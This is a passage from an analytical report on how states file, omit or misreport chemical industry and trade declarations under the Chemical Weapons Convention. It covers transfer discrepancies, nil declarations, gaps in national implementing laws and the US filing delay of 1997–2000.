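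A third gap arises when a state files one part of a declaration and omits another. For 2023 Guatemala sent only an update on its other chemical production facilities. For 2024 it sent national totals for Schedules 2 and 3 but no update. Because Guatemala had filed something, it would not have been among the eight. The Secretariat could still make an ordinary request for clarification, but it would have to notice that part of the declaration was missing.

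### Which sites remain open to inspection

A missing annual declaration affects inspections as well as statistics, because a site's status can change from year to year as its output rises or falls. When a state that has declared plants sends nothing, the Secretariat cannot tell from the declarations whether those plants still qualify for inspection.

Kazakhstan is a current example. On 2 April 2024 it declared Schedule 3 plant sites and other chemical production facilities for 2023, but it then sent no report on 2024 and no forecast for 2025 or 2026. If the Schedule 3 plants have stopped production, Kazakhstan owed no forecast for them and the Secretariat has no reason to inspect them. If they are still running and the National Authority has stopped filing, they may belong among the sites from which the Secretariat selects for inspection.

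In this position, the Secretariat can mistakenly send inspectors to a site that no longer qualifies, which wastes a visit and gives the host state grounds to object, or leave out one that does qualify. To avoid both mistakes, it has to write to the state and wait for a reply. The Secretariat sent 171 requests for clarification in 2002, and 77 of them concerned problems that affected inspections. Late or missing declarations accounted for 28 of the 77, and unclear or incomplete ones for the rest.

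For Schedule 2 and 3 sites, the autumn forecast reduces the uncertainty. Plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals need no forecast, so the Secretariat has only the list from the initial declaration and the yearly updates to it. By 2003, states disagreed over whether the previous year's list remained valid until the next update arrived.

That disagreement affects a state's incentive to file. If the old list stays valid, a state that sends no update gains nothing, because its plants can still be selected for inspection. If the old list lapses, a state can remove all of those plants from the inspection pool by not filing. The first reading seems safer, although inspectors may occasionally travel to a plant that has shut.

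Late and missing declarations also shift inspections onto the states that file on time. Suppose the Secretariat picks ten of 100 inspectable sites at random, so each has a 10 per cent chance of inspection. If it leaves out 20 sites because their states have not filed, the chance for each of the other 80 rises to 12.5 per cent. In practice, some sites are more likely to be picked than others, but the effect is in the same direction. In 2003, the OPCW described this as an undue disadvantage for punctual states.

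### The case for and against compulsory nil declarations

A state can remove this doubt by submitting a nil entry, as Latvia did for 2024. Latvia had declared Schedule 2 plant sites for 2023. For 2024 it sent a nil entry under that heading, along with an update on its other chemical production facilities. The Secretariat therefore knew that Latvia was reporting no declarable Schedule 2 plant activity and had not simply forgotten a form.

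In May 1997, within weeks of the Convention taking effect, the Conference recognised that this practice was useful for Schedule 2 and 3 plants that had stopped their declarable activities, but left it voluntary. The OPCW found that only a very few states read Article VI as requiring it. In 2003 the Secretariat recommended that states agree to report on previously declared facilities every year, even those that had fallen below the threshold. It also listed nil declarations as an issue for that year's review conference, where states examine how the whole treaty is working.

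The Executive Council's 2007 request for on-time filing did not make nil declarations compulsory, and they were still voluntary in June 2025.

Few states send nil declarations. Fourteen did so for 2023. For 2024, 11 did, about one in ten of the states that did not declare any activities that year. Some states also send them irregularly, such as Mongolia and Namibia, which did so for 2023 and 2025 but not for 2024. They probably had nothing to declare in 2024 either, but without a nil declaration this is unconfirmed.

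Requiring every state to file something would end this ambiguity. The Secretariat would know that every state owed a declaration, so it could publish a reporting rate like the Arms Trade Treaty's. A government that hid a plant would have to make a false statement signed by an official, whereas at present it can stay silent and later blame a misunderstanding. A country with no industry would have little paperwork, because it could make the same nil entry under every heading. Filing every year might also help keep a small National Authority functioning, since someone would have to prepare the declaration.

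A nil declaration, however, is weak evidence unless the office has looked for declarable activity, which takes most of the effort. A small office with no list of importers and no legal power to question them could tick "no" in five minutes. The Secretariat would then hold a formal assurance based on nothing, and might be less inclined to ask further questions.

Compulsory nil declarations would also turn many harmless silences into breaches. If every state had behaved as it did for 2024, the rule would have produced 92 violations, most of them probably by countries with no relevant industry. Tanzman and Kellman's concern that serious violations could get lost among technical ones applies here. The extra work would fall mainly on governments with small offices, some of which already struggle to file the declarations they owe.

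A nil declaration would not settle a real suspicion either. In February 2025 Sudan sent a nil declaration for 2024. By July the Executive Council had received requests from Mauritania, Chad and Benin for clarification from Sudan. The OPCW recorded that delegations were still making statements on the matter in March 2026, under the agenda item on the threat from chemical weapons use. The declaration did not answer the other states' questions, but their requests do not show that it was false, since it covered only declarable industry and trade.

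The Secretariat's narrower proposal of 2003 would avoid most of these drawbacks, because it would apply only to facilities that a state had already declared. For 2024, it would have required Kazakhstan to give an explicit answer about its plants. It would have required the same of Guatemala if it covered plants that make unscheduled chemicals. If states had extended the rule to national totals, it would also have covered Malta and Syria. The added burden would be small, and nearly all the benefit for planning inspections would remain.

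The narrower rule would do nothing about the 84 states that were silent for both 2023 and 2024. A bare "nothing to declare" from them every year would add little to what the Secretariat already has. A less frequent statement of how each government had checked, including which importers it had asked and whether it had used customs records, would be more informative. The Secretariat could compare that statement with trade partners' declarations and see whether the search could have found anything.

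## Incomplete declarations: plants left out and trade figures that do not match

A state can meet every deadline and still file an incomplete declaration. After 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). Exporting and importing states also disagreed about 567 of the 807 transfers in 2023 that were large enough to declare. Most of these mismatches have ordinary explanations. A plant that a government has never identified could matter more, and the Secretariat has almost no way of finding one from The Hague.

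### Which omissions the Secretariat can detect from its desk

An incomplete declaration may lack a whole part, leave out a plant, contain a wrong figure or omit trade that the partner country has reported. Whether the Secretariat notices depends on whether it has another record to compare with the declaration.

| What is wrong | Can the Secretariat detect it from declarations? |
|---|---|
| A part is missing | Usually, if the state filed that part in an earlier year |
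| The state has never identified a plant | No, unless public information or another state points to it |
| A figure is wrong | Sometimes, if it is implausible or contradicts another figure |
| Only one side declares a trade | Yes, if the quantity is above the threshold, but not which side is wrong |

States with plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals must update an existing list of them every year, so the Secretariat can count the plants left out of an update. For 2017, 74 of the 80 states with such plants updated their lists in full, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). That left 116 of 4,417 plants without a current entry. For 2023, the updates covered 99.5 per cent of plants.

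Wrong figures are harder to spot unless the error is very large. Someone will probably query a state that declares 15,000 tonnes instead of 15,000 kilograms, but nobody at the OPCW has a reason to query a plant that reports 40 tonnes instead of 60.

The Secretariat can also compare a state's national totals with its plant declarations. In 2003 the OPCW found that the two matched for the production, processing and consumption of Schedule 2 chemicals, while about 70 per cent of import data did not match the data on exports. The match between totals and plant declarations does not show that every plant was declared, because the same National Authority compiles both, and a plant it does not know about is missing from both. Comparing export and import figures is a better test because they come from two governments, although this also makes them more likely to disagree.

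### Plants that governments have not identified

By the end of 2002 the major chemical producers had completed their initial declarations, but the OPCW was still concerned that some states had not identified all the plants they had to declare. Since mid-2001 its Secretariat had been searching public sources for plants that might be declarable and passing what it found to the governments concerned. These findings could only start an enquiry. A trade directory may show that a factory exists and what it sells, but it rarely gives the tonnage of each chemical, so the government still has to ask the company.

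It is difficult to tell how many plants governments found as a result, because the world totals do not separate new plants from old ones that a government had overlooked. By the end of 2002, 60 states had declared 4,117 plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. At the end of 2024, 80 states had 4,617 such declarable plants. The increase includes plants in countries that joined later and newly built plants, and closures partly offset it. In Britain, the number of organisations declaring such production fell from 141 in 2002 to 69 in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

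Some plants were missing because states read the rules differently. In the early years, each state chose its own concentration limit, from zero to 30 per cent, below which it exempted mixtures containing a Schedule 2 chemical. As a result, inspectors saw identical industrial processes declared in one state but not in another. The Conference settled on 30 per cent for Schedule 3 chemicals and Schedule 2 precursors in 2000, but it did not agree limits for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009. In 2003 states were still arguing about "captive use", in which a plant makes a scheduled chemical and consumes it in the next step without isolating it.

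Site boundaries caused similar problems. When some companies reorganised into separate business units, their governments began to declare only part of what had been a single Schedule 2 site, which reduced the area inspectors could enter. Another state left plants below the threshold out of its figures for a declared site, although the Secretariat thought the threshold applied to the site as a whole. In such cases, a government may sincerely believe that its declaration is complete.

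Inspections reveal plants that states have declared by mistake. Between 2010 and 2018, inspectors made 65 visits to sites that turned out not to qualify for inspection, equivalent to about 3 per cent of industry inspections in those years. Such visits fell from 14 in 2010 to five in 2018. There were two in 2023 (OPCW, 2024) and three in 2024.

These visits can identify plants declared by mistake but not plants left out, because routine inspections cover only declared sites. If governments wrongly omitted plants as often as they wrongly included them, over 100 would be missing from a world list of about 4,400 inspectable plants making unscheduled chemicals. The real number is probably higher, because an official has to fill in a form to include a plant by mistake, while a plant is left out if nobody looks for it.

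At sites that do qualify, inspectors often find gaps in the declarations but seldom anything serious. They asked for more information in declarations after 116 of 196 inspections in 2023, and made similar observations in 180 of 241 inspections in 2018. In 2018, 2023 and 2024, only 10 to 13 inspections a year found an issue that needed further attention from the state.

### Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals

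For Schedule 1 chemicals, both the sending and the receiving state must notify the Secretariat of each shipment in advance and declare it again the following year. In the early years, one of them often failed to do so. The summary of the OPCW's 2003 report puts the share of transfers that both states notified at about two-thirds, but the detailed chapter puts it at about one-third. Both passages state that about 15 per cent of the transfers notified by both states caused problems. The two states might give different dates or chemical names, and the Secretariat could not always tell whether two notices described one shipment or two.

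Part of the difficulty was the rule that states must give 30 days' notice before transferring a Schedule 1 chemical. Laboratories use one such chemical, saxitoxin, to test seafood for paralytic shellfish poisoning, and they cannot wait 30 days for a sample during an outbreak. At Canada's request, states changed the rule in October 1999 to allow notice on the day of transfer for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams.

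The record is now much better. The sending and receiving states both notified all six transfers in 2017, which together amounted to less than a third of a gram. Both notified nine of the ten transfers in 2022 and 28 of the 29 in 2023. The Secretariat received notice of only 33 transfers in 2000, so a fall in the number of transfers does not explain the improvement.

Schedule 1 trade is relatively easy to reconcile because each notice describes one shipment and governments know who handles the chemicals. Britain licensed 11 organisations to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes in 2025, but its national totals for Schedules 2 and 3 combined data from 253 organisations.

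### How often export and import totals disagree

For Schedules 2 and 3, the Secretariat compares yearly totals instead of individual shipments. It checks the quantity of a chemical that one state declared exporting to another against the quantity the second state declared importing from the first. If the difference exceeds the declaration threshold for that chemical (30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals), the Secretariat records a transfer discrepancy. Each year it sends every state concerned a letter listing that state's discrepancies, with a blank where one side declared nothing.

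The next table gives the results for four years of trade. The 2019 figures come from *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a summary of OPCW data by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. The other figures come from the OPCW's own reports.

| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
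| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

These rates are close to the 70 per cent that the OPCW gave in 2003, but the measure may have changed. In 2002 the Secretariat queried differences of at least 20 per cent, whereas its threshold is now a fixed quantity. A difference of 31 tonnes in a Schedule 3 chemical therefore counts as a discrepancy whether the states traded 31 tonnes or 10,000. The rates show how often states' figures disagree, but not by how much.

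The annual counts do not include the tonnage of the discrepancies, but a minimum can be calculated. Of the 546 discrepancies for 2017, 383 concerned Schedule 3 chemicals. Each was larger than 30 tonnes, so they totalled more than 11,490 tonnes, or 2.6 per cent of the 442,276 tonnes of Schedule 3 trade declared for that year. The true figure could be many times higher, since this minimum assumes that every discrepancy was only just over the threshold. The total can also count the same cargo twice. For instance, an importer that names the wrong exporting country creates one discrepancy with the real exporter and another with the country it named.

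The comparison also gives some information about states that declare nothing. According to the declarations for 2023, 124 states traded in Schedule 3 chemicals that year, but only 102 states had sent the Secretariat a declaration for 2023 by the end of 2024, including 14 nil declarations. At least 22 states therefore sent nothing and appear in the trade record only because their partners named them. Some of them may have had no duty to declare, because half of all transfers that year were below the threshold.

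The Secretariat cannot make this comparison for exports to countries outside the Convention, because those countries do not declare how much they received. Seven states declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries for 2023. The exporting state must still obtain an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states what the chemical is for and the buyer's government confirms that the use is permitted.

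Discrepancies also occur in larger and more experienced offices. The OPCW (2025) reported a meeting on discrepancies among Western states and some of their trading partners in Eastern Europe. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 16 states that sent participants.

### Why customs records are a poor source

Many states take their trade figures from customs records. Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit tariff codes that the World Customs Organization maintains and most countries use. If a code covers several chemicals, the records show the total imported under that code but not how much of it was a scheduled chemical.

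In 2010 the Secretariat began working with the World Customs Organization to give the most traded scheduled chemicals their own codes. The edition of the Harmonized System that took effect in January 2017 included codes for 33 chemicals, and the two organisations planned to add another 15 in the 2022 edition. States have declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's National Authority on the OPCW's 2024 list. The 48 matter most for trade, but even some of these share a code. Ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine, both in Schedule 3, come under 2922.17, so an officer who relies on the code can easily record one as the other. Better codes alone have not solved the problem, since the discrepancy rate was 66 per cent in their first year and about 70 per cent in later years.

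Mixtures also cause mismatches. A widely traded flame retardant contains two Schedule 2 chemicals, and the mixture has its own registry number as well as one for each ingredient. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives an example in which the exporting state declares 58 tonnes of the mixture and the importing state declares 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes of the ingredients. The totals are equal, but the Secretariat's comparison produces three discrepancies.

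The two states may also disagree about which country they traded with. If a French company sells a chemical that it made in Germany and shipped from Rotterdam, the importer could plausibly name France, Germany or the Netherlands as the source. In 2008 the Conference adopted guidelines saying that the importing state should name the country that dispatched the goods and the exporting state should name their final destination. The guidelines also ask states to declare goods that physically enter or leave a free port, even if the goods never pass through customs. Traders often move chemicals through free ports without the National Authority knowing. A country that re-exports a cargo this way can record no trade at all and so have two discrepancies, one with the original exporter and one with the final buyer.

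Timing is a simpler cause of mismatched trade figures. When a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter counts the cargo in one year and the importer in the next. Both declarations are correct, but the totals don't match in either year. Late declarations also create temporary discrepancies.

Different national thresholds have a similar effect. Under guidelines the Conference adopted in 2002, states should add up all trade in a chemical before comparing the total with the threshold. Some states instead collect figures only from companies whose own trade exceeds the threshold. In one OPCW example, the exporting state counts only the company that passed the 1-tonne threshold and declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importing state declares 2.6 tonnes. Britain avoids this by having no minimum quantity for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.

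Two states can follow the rules and still declare different figures for the same trade, because a state may set a lower concentration limit than the agreed 30 per cent. If the exporting state counts every mixture above 10 per cent and the importing state counts only those above 30 per cent, the first might declare 25.8 tonnes and the second 21, and neither would have to amend its figure.

Errors in filling in declarations are among the most frequent causes of mismatched trade figures. Offices confuse litres with kilograms, or read 1,500 tonnes as one and a half because their country writes decimals with a comma. The OPCW also warns of officials who enter trade with Switzerland under SWZ, the code for Swaziland, or mix up the two Koreas. Some importers also do not know that they have to report. A firm that buys an ingredient for detergent may never have heard of the Convention, and many governments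 lack the legal power to demand its records.

### Tracing a gap of 75 tonnes

Triethanolamine is a Schedule 3 chemical used in detergents, cosmetics and cement additives. Suppose one state declares exports of 120 tonnes of it to another in 2024, and the second declares imports of only 45 tonnes. The 75-tonne gap exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so both states receive a letter.

The importing state's office first checks that the letter gives the state's figure correctly, then looks for errors in its records and for similar gaps in earlier years. It compares its list of companies with customs and licensing data, asks the companies to check their figures, and contacts the exporting state. In this invented case, the two offices find four causes.

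| Tonnes | What happened | Who corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | A ship left on 20 December 2024 and arrived on 9 January 2025 | Nobody; the Secretariat allows for the cargo in both years |
| 18 | A trader stored the chemical in a free port, and customs did not record it | The importing state adds 18 tonnes |
| 12 | Two small firms bought 6 tonnes each, but the importing state asks only firms that import more than 30 | The importing state adds 12 tonnes |
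| 10 | The exporter reported the full 25 tonnes of a mixture that contained 15 tonnes of triethanolamine | The exporting state subtracts 10 tonnes |

The corrected figures are 110 tonnes of exports and 75 tonnes of imports, and the 35-tonne difference was at sea on New Year's Eve. Nobody had diverted anything, but both original declarations contained errors, and the importing state had failed to declare 30 tonnes.

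The offices might well stop before they found all four causes. Once they have accounted for the ship and the free port, the unexplained gap is 22 tonnes, which is below the threshold at which the Secretariat treats a gap as a discrepancy. The discrepancy could therefore be closed while the exporter went on reporting the full weight of its mixtures and the importing state went on ignoring small firms.

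The two offices can also find it hard to cooperate. Some countries' laws forbid their offices to share trade data that companies regard as confidential, and the exporting office may be able to give only an approximate date and the port of entry. Since 2017 the Secretariat has given each discrepancy a code, so that officials can discuss it by ordinary email without naming the other state or the quantity.

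### How often states answer the Secretariat's questions

The Secretariat began asking for clarifications systematically in 2000. Over the next three years it sent 537 requests to 124 states, and by the end of 2002 it had received at least a partial answer to 352 of them, or 66 per cent. The response rate depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject of the request, 2000–2002 | Requests | Answered at least in part |
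|---|---|---|
| Unclear or incomplete data that affected inspections | 120 | 107 (89%) |
| Overdue declarations | 76 | 54 (71%) |
| Export and import totals at least 20 per cent apart | 194 | 136 (70%) |
| Missing or inconsistent information on transfers | 89 | 19 (21%) |
| Riot control agents and unclear national totals | 58 | 36 (62%) |

States answered most of the questions that affected inspections, perhaps because a plant's own records usually contain the answer. They answered only about a fifth of the questions about missing or inconsistent information on transfers. To reply, a state might have had to find a trader it did not know existed, and it faced no immediate consequence for not replying.

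In 2004 the Executive Council set a deadline of 90 days for replies. By 2018 there were few questions about whether a site qualified for inspection, and the Secretariat and the states concerned were settling them through discussion, without a formal request. Mismatched trade figures remained the larger problem, with 546 discrepancies for 2017.

A reply does not necessarily resolve a discrepancy. The reply form includes the option "not identified", which a state chooses to confirm that it has checked its figures and found nothing wrong. If both states choose it, the Secretariat is left with two officially confirmed figures that cannot both be a full account of the same trade.

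### What a mismatch can prove

A discrepancy between two states' figures for the same trade does not by itself show which state made a mistake, or whether either did. Both figures can be correct if the chemicals were shipped in late December and arrived in January, or if the states apply different concentration limits. Combined with shipping documents or company records, a discrepancy can prove that an importing state left out a quantity it had to declare, which would be a breach of the Convention, though usually a minor one.

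A discrepancy in the trade figures is weak evidence that someone diverted the chemical to make weapons, because about 70 per cent of transfers above the threshold have one. Even if every diversion produced a discrepancy, one would be only about 1.4 times as likely in a case of diversion as in ordinary trade (100 divided by 70). An analyst who had put the chance of diversion for a particular transfer at 1 in 1,000 should raise it to no more than about 1.4 in 1,000 after learning of the discrepancy.

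Matching figures do not rule out diversion either. A government that wanted triethanolamine for weapons could import 120 tonnes, declare all 120 and divert some of it afterwards. The national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals leave out consumption, so they would not show the diversion. The government could also make the chemical in an undeclared plant and avoid foreign trade.

Ordinary errors still do harm, because they make trade data less useful for detecting anything else. If only 5 per cent of ordinary transfers had discrepancies, a mismatch could be up to 20 times as likely in a case of diversion as in an ordinary transfer, and the Secretariat would have about 40 cases a year to examine instead of more than 500. Better tariff codes and common reporting rules would make a suspicious case easier to notice, even though most of the errors they removed would be innocent.

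Until then, the circumstances of a discrepancy matter more than its existence. A large gap that recurs every year deserves closer attention if the country has no known user of the chemical and its government does not reply to questions about it. Even then, an accusation would be premature, and the sensible next step is to ask for shipping and company records.

On-site investigation has produced stronger evidence of concealment. Since 2014 a Secretariat team has visited sites, interviewed people and taken samples to investigate Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme, which is separate from its industry declarations. By the end of 2024 Syria had amended that declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and activities with six warfare agents. Nineteen of the 26 issues the team had raised were still unresolved. One issue concerned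 traces of a warfare agent in storage containers at a plant that Syria said had never produced the agent. Comparing import and export totals could not have revealed those traces.

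## Why states fail to declare: missing laws, weak offices and lack of will

The filing record shows which states declared late, incompletely or not at all, but seldom why. A government may lack the legal power to make companies report their figures. It may have the power but lack adequate staff, records or chemical knowledge to use it. It may choose not to report because other work seems more urgent or because it has something to hide. The remedy depends on the cause, since training will not help if a government is concealing a plant, nor will a new law if nobody in the office has time to apply it.

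### Telling the causes apart

The three causes often occur together. A ministry that gives the Convention a low priority may never draft the law or hire the staff, so a missing law or a weak office can result from a lack of will. Any of the three could explain a single missing declaration, so the state's behaviour over several years is more informative, especially after it has passed a law or received help.

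| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power to demand data | The state declares what the government owns but not what private firms own, and files soon after a law takes effect | It filed on time in earlier years under the same laws |
| Too few staff or too little knowledge | Punctuality changes when staff change, errors run in both directions, and the state files once someone helps | The office is large and experienced |
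| Other work comes first | The state has the money and skills, and files after a minister takes an interest | It tried to file and could not get the data |
| Concealment | The same sensitive item stays out of the declaration after help and direct questions | The omitted item is harmless, or the state adds it when asked |

### Why an office depends on goodwill without a law

Suppose Harbour Additives, the invented factory, operated in a country with no implementing law (domestic law that makes the Convention binding on companies). The National Authority could write to the company and ask how much thiodiglycol it had used, but the company would have good reasons not to reply. Its figures might help a competitor, and without a law on confidentiality the Authority could not promise to protect them. Declaring 12 tonnes would also make the factory liable to an inspection of up to 96 hours. A rival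 that ignored the letter would avoid both risks. A voluntary system therefore works worst with firms that are breaking the rules, because they have the most to lose by replying.

Goldman, a US Commerce Department official whose office processed more than 700 company declarations a year, said in a 2002 speech that the duty to pass penal legislation was "paramount".

The Secretariat checks national laws against a list of basic measures that every state needs, even one with no chemical plants. These measures include definitions, a ban on the activities the Convention prohibits, penalties, control and reporting of trade in scheduled chemicals, and a legal basis for detailed regulations. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports how national laws stood on 31 July 2025 and in 2013, when the Secretariat began using the list.

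| Laws on record | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| Cover some of them | 35 | 36 |
| None | 47 | 27 |

The last row includes states that have told the Secretariat they have no law and states that have told it nothing. Twenty-five of the 27 had reported a draft law at some point, but some drafts had been stalled for years. In March 2025 the Secretariat wrote to every state party to ask for an update. Only nine of the 27 replied (33 per cent), compared with 127 of the other 166 (77 per cent). The low reply rate among states without laws suggests that many of them also have a weak office or little interest in the subject.

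Even a state with all the basic measures may be unable to compel a factory to report its production. The basic list covers trade, while the power to demand production figures is on a second list, for states with declarable plants. In July 2025, 134 states reported full rules for collecting data on Schedule 3 trade, but 119 reported them for Schedule 3 production and 118 for plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. Many of the others have no such plants, but the OPCW noted that some states with declarable plants had not reported any measures from the second list.

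### Whether states with laws file more reliably

The OPCW's 2003 review named missing laws and other gaps in national preparation as the most common apparent reasons for overdue initial declarations. Readers can check this explanation against the OPCW's state-by-state list from November 1998. The table below leaves out Viet Nam, whose deadline had not yet arrived.

| Position on 2 November 1998 | Had filed at least part | Had filed nothing |
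|---|---|---|
| Law on record (39 states) | 39 | 0 |
| No law on record (78 states) | 44 | 34 |

Every state with a law on record had filed something, while 44 per cent of the states without one had filed nothing. This strong association overstates the effect of the laws, because governments had to send the Secretariat a copy or description of them. A state whose office did no paperwork would appear in the table as having neither a law nor a declaration, even if it had passed a law.

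A government can apparently produce a first declaration without a dedicated law, although it would have more trouble showing that the declaration was complete. The 44 states that filed without a law on record included Canada, Poland, Spain and India. OPCW records show that India filed its declarations in May and June 1997, and by the end of 1999 it was one of six countries that together had 80 per cent of the world's inspectable Schedule 3 sites. India may have relied on existing licensing powers or on companies' cooperation. The statement of reasons for its later law, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, made the National Authority responsible for collecting data and checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness.

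The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) lists 74 states that had not reported a full set of basic laws by July 2021. Of the 75 states that had declared activities for 2017 on time, at least nine (12 per cent) were on the list, including Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. Of the 21 states that were late for 2024, seven (33 per cent) were on it. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but states with incomplete laws do seem more likely to be late.

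Missing laws still cannot explain most of the lateness. Fourteen of the 21 late states, including Belgium, Denmark and Singapore, had reported all the basic laws by 2021. Five of the other seven (Ecuador, Guatemala, Iraq, Kuwait and Nigeria) had been on time for 2017, so unless they had since weakened their laws, something else had changed.

The number of states with complete basic laws rose by 23 between 2013 and 2025, yet about as many states were late with their declarations for 2024 as for 2013. Many of the new laws may have been in countries with little to declare. A new law may also lead a state to declare for the first time. If that declaration is late, the number of late filers rises even though the Secretariat has more information than before.

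### How the United States filed three years late

The United States is the clearest case of a missing law, though it had helped design the Convention and had one of the world's largest chemical industries. On the deadline, 29 May 1997, it declared its chemical weapons, weapons production facilities and Schedule 1 facilities. The government owned the weapons and could describe them from its own records. Most of the remaining declarable plants belonged to private companies, and no American law yet required them to report.

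| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 April 1997 | The United States ratifies the Convention |
| 29 May 1997 | It declares its weapons and Schedule 1 facilities, but not the rest of its industry |
| 21 October 1998 | The implementing Act gives the government power to require declarations and admit inspectors |
| 25 June 1999 | President Clinton orders agencies to write the regulations |
| 21 July 1999 | The Commerce Department publishes draft rules |
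| 30 December 1999 | The rules take effect |
| 30 March 2000 | Companies must send their figures to the Commerce Department |
| April 2000 | The government declares its Schedule 1, 2 and 3 facilities |

The US industry declaration reached the Secretariat in April 2000, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Chemical and biological weapon*. It was almost three years late and still incomplete. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), a press release of 8 May, reported that 84 sites handling the more sensitive chemicals were due for inspection. The Commerce Department was still processing information on about 475 sites that made other organic chemicals. The United States had declared sites of that kind too by the end of the year.

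The Act authorised the government to demand reports, but companies also needed rules that told them which activities to report, on what forms and by when. Writing those rules took 14 months. The delay also added to the companies' work. In the draft *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), the U.S. Department of Commerce asked Schedule 2 plants to submit their annual declarations for 1997 and 1998 together with figures from 1994, 1995 and 1996.

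Once the rules were in force, the government collected the data and filed within about four months. This speed suggests that the missing rules had been the immediate obstacle and that the companies could report. It does not explain why the government took 32 months after ratification to put them in place.

Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, blamed the delay on the American system of government and a lack of focus in the administration. She described a bureaucratic logjam, not resistance from industry, which had helped win the Senate's approval of the treaty. The United States therefore lacked the legal power to demand the data, and it lacked that power for so long because no one who could have created it considered it urgent enough.

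The American delay meant more inspections for other states. By the end of 1999 the United States was the only country with a sizeable chemical industry that had not declared it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (2000). European governments protested that their countries had received close to 60 per cent of industry inspections in 1998. The Secretariat had planned to inspect American plants in 1999, but when it became clear that it could not, it moved some of those inspections to other countries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reported that this caused resentment. In talks on the budget for 2000, members insisted that inspectors make their first visits to American sites before returning to plants elsewhere.

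The American delay also meant fewer inspections overall. In June 1999 the OPCW's Director-General expected only a "token rate" of industry inspections for the rest of the year, although the inspectors could have managed two or three a week. The following February, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Eighteenth Session of the Executive Council* (2000), he said the organisation had placed "artificial limitations" on industry inspections because of the delay.

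The OPCW (2001) counted 94 industry inspections in 1998, 80 in 1999 and 140 in 2000. Much of the increase in 2000 came from 48 inspections of plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, which the Convention opened to inspection that year. Without them, the total would have been 92, close to the 1998 level. The United States was one of five countries that together received most of 2000's Schedule 2 inspections.

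American cooperation remained limited after the rules took effect. The Commerce Department planned to host fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted, and no more than one team at a time, saying it was short of money and staff. In one of the world's richest countries, such a shortage mainly reflects what the government chooses to fund. Some smaller states that cite a lack of resources may also be choosing not to fund the work, though this is harder to tell from outside.

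### What late states say about their difficulties

In 2007 the Executive Council asked states that expected to declare late to tell the Secretariat why, but few do. Of the 18 states that sent at least part of their 2017 declaration late, only five gave a reason.

| Reason given for a late 2017 declaration | States |
|---|---|
| Logistical difficulties | 3 |
| Difficulty in preparing the declaration | 1 |
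| Difficulty in identifying declarable activities and collecting data, as well as logistics | 1 |
| None | 13 |

None of the five states that answered cited a missing law, although a lack of legal power could explain the difficulty in collecting data. "Logistical difficulties" is a vague phrase that could include getting the documents to The Hague, since only 44 states sent their declarations through the OPCW's encrypted system that year and others had to arrange delivery by hand. Five answers are too few to rank the causes, and the 13 states that did not answer may have been overworked, embarrassed or indifferent.

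States also rarely give advance warning. For 2024, only Denmark told the Secretariat before the deadline that it expected difficulties (OPCW, 2025), and 20 other states were then late without warning. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore gave notice for 2025 (OPCW, 2026). A warning takes one letter and requires no company data, so when a government with a functioning office sends none, inattention seems a more likely explanation than inability.

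In 2025 a few states told the Secretariat that they had struggled with a related task, the yearly update on national laws, because of limited staff, staff turnover, a lack of technical expertise and poor systems for keeping institutional knowledge. The same offices usually handle industry declarations, though these states were not explaining late ones. Some states reported less complete laws than they had in earlier years, and several corrected their answers after the Secretariat questioned them. The OPCW attributed such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping. A number of governments also said they had no full overview of their own laws on the subject, and a National Authority may not hear when another ministry changes one.

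Staff turnover could similarly damage a declaration. An office with two officials may keep its list of importers and its contacts at each firm in one person's files. If that person leaves in January, the successor has until the end of March to rebuild the list, learn the rules on mixtures and thresholds, and persuade companies to reply.

Nearly every state now has an office of some kind. At the end of 2000, 75 per cent of states had given the Secretariat details of a National Authority. By July 2025 only Somalia had not designated one. But a government can designate an office by naming an official who has other duties and no budget, so designation is little evidence that the office can find and question firms.

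Some states also lack the technical knowledge to declare correctly. In its 2003 review, the OPCW reported that states declared about 500 chemicals a year without a structural formula or a registry number, the unique code that identifies a chemical. Some named only a group of chemicals. The Secretariat then had to work out which chemical the state meant. These errors suggest that officials did not understand the forms, because a government that wanted to hide a chemical would have little reason to declare it badly.

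Kuwait's record shows that a capable office can fall behind. It sent its declaration for 2017 on 24 January 2018, more than two months early, but its declaration for 2024 was almost a year late. It still had not reported a full set of laws by 2021, so incomplete laws had not prevented the early filing. But the task had grown from reporting only national totals for Schedule 3 and other chemical production facilities for 2017 to also covering Schedule 2 plant sites for 2024, which require detailed figures for each plant. A heavier workload, a change of staff or a lapse of attention could each explain the delay.

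### Myanmar and the limits of offering help

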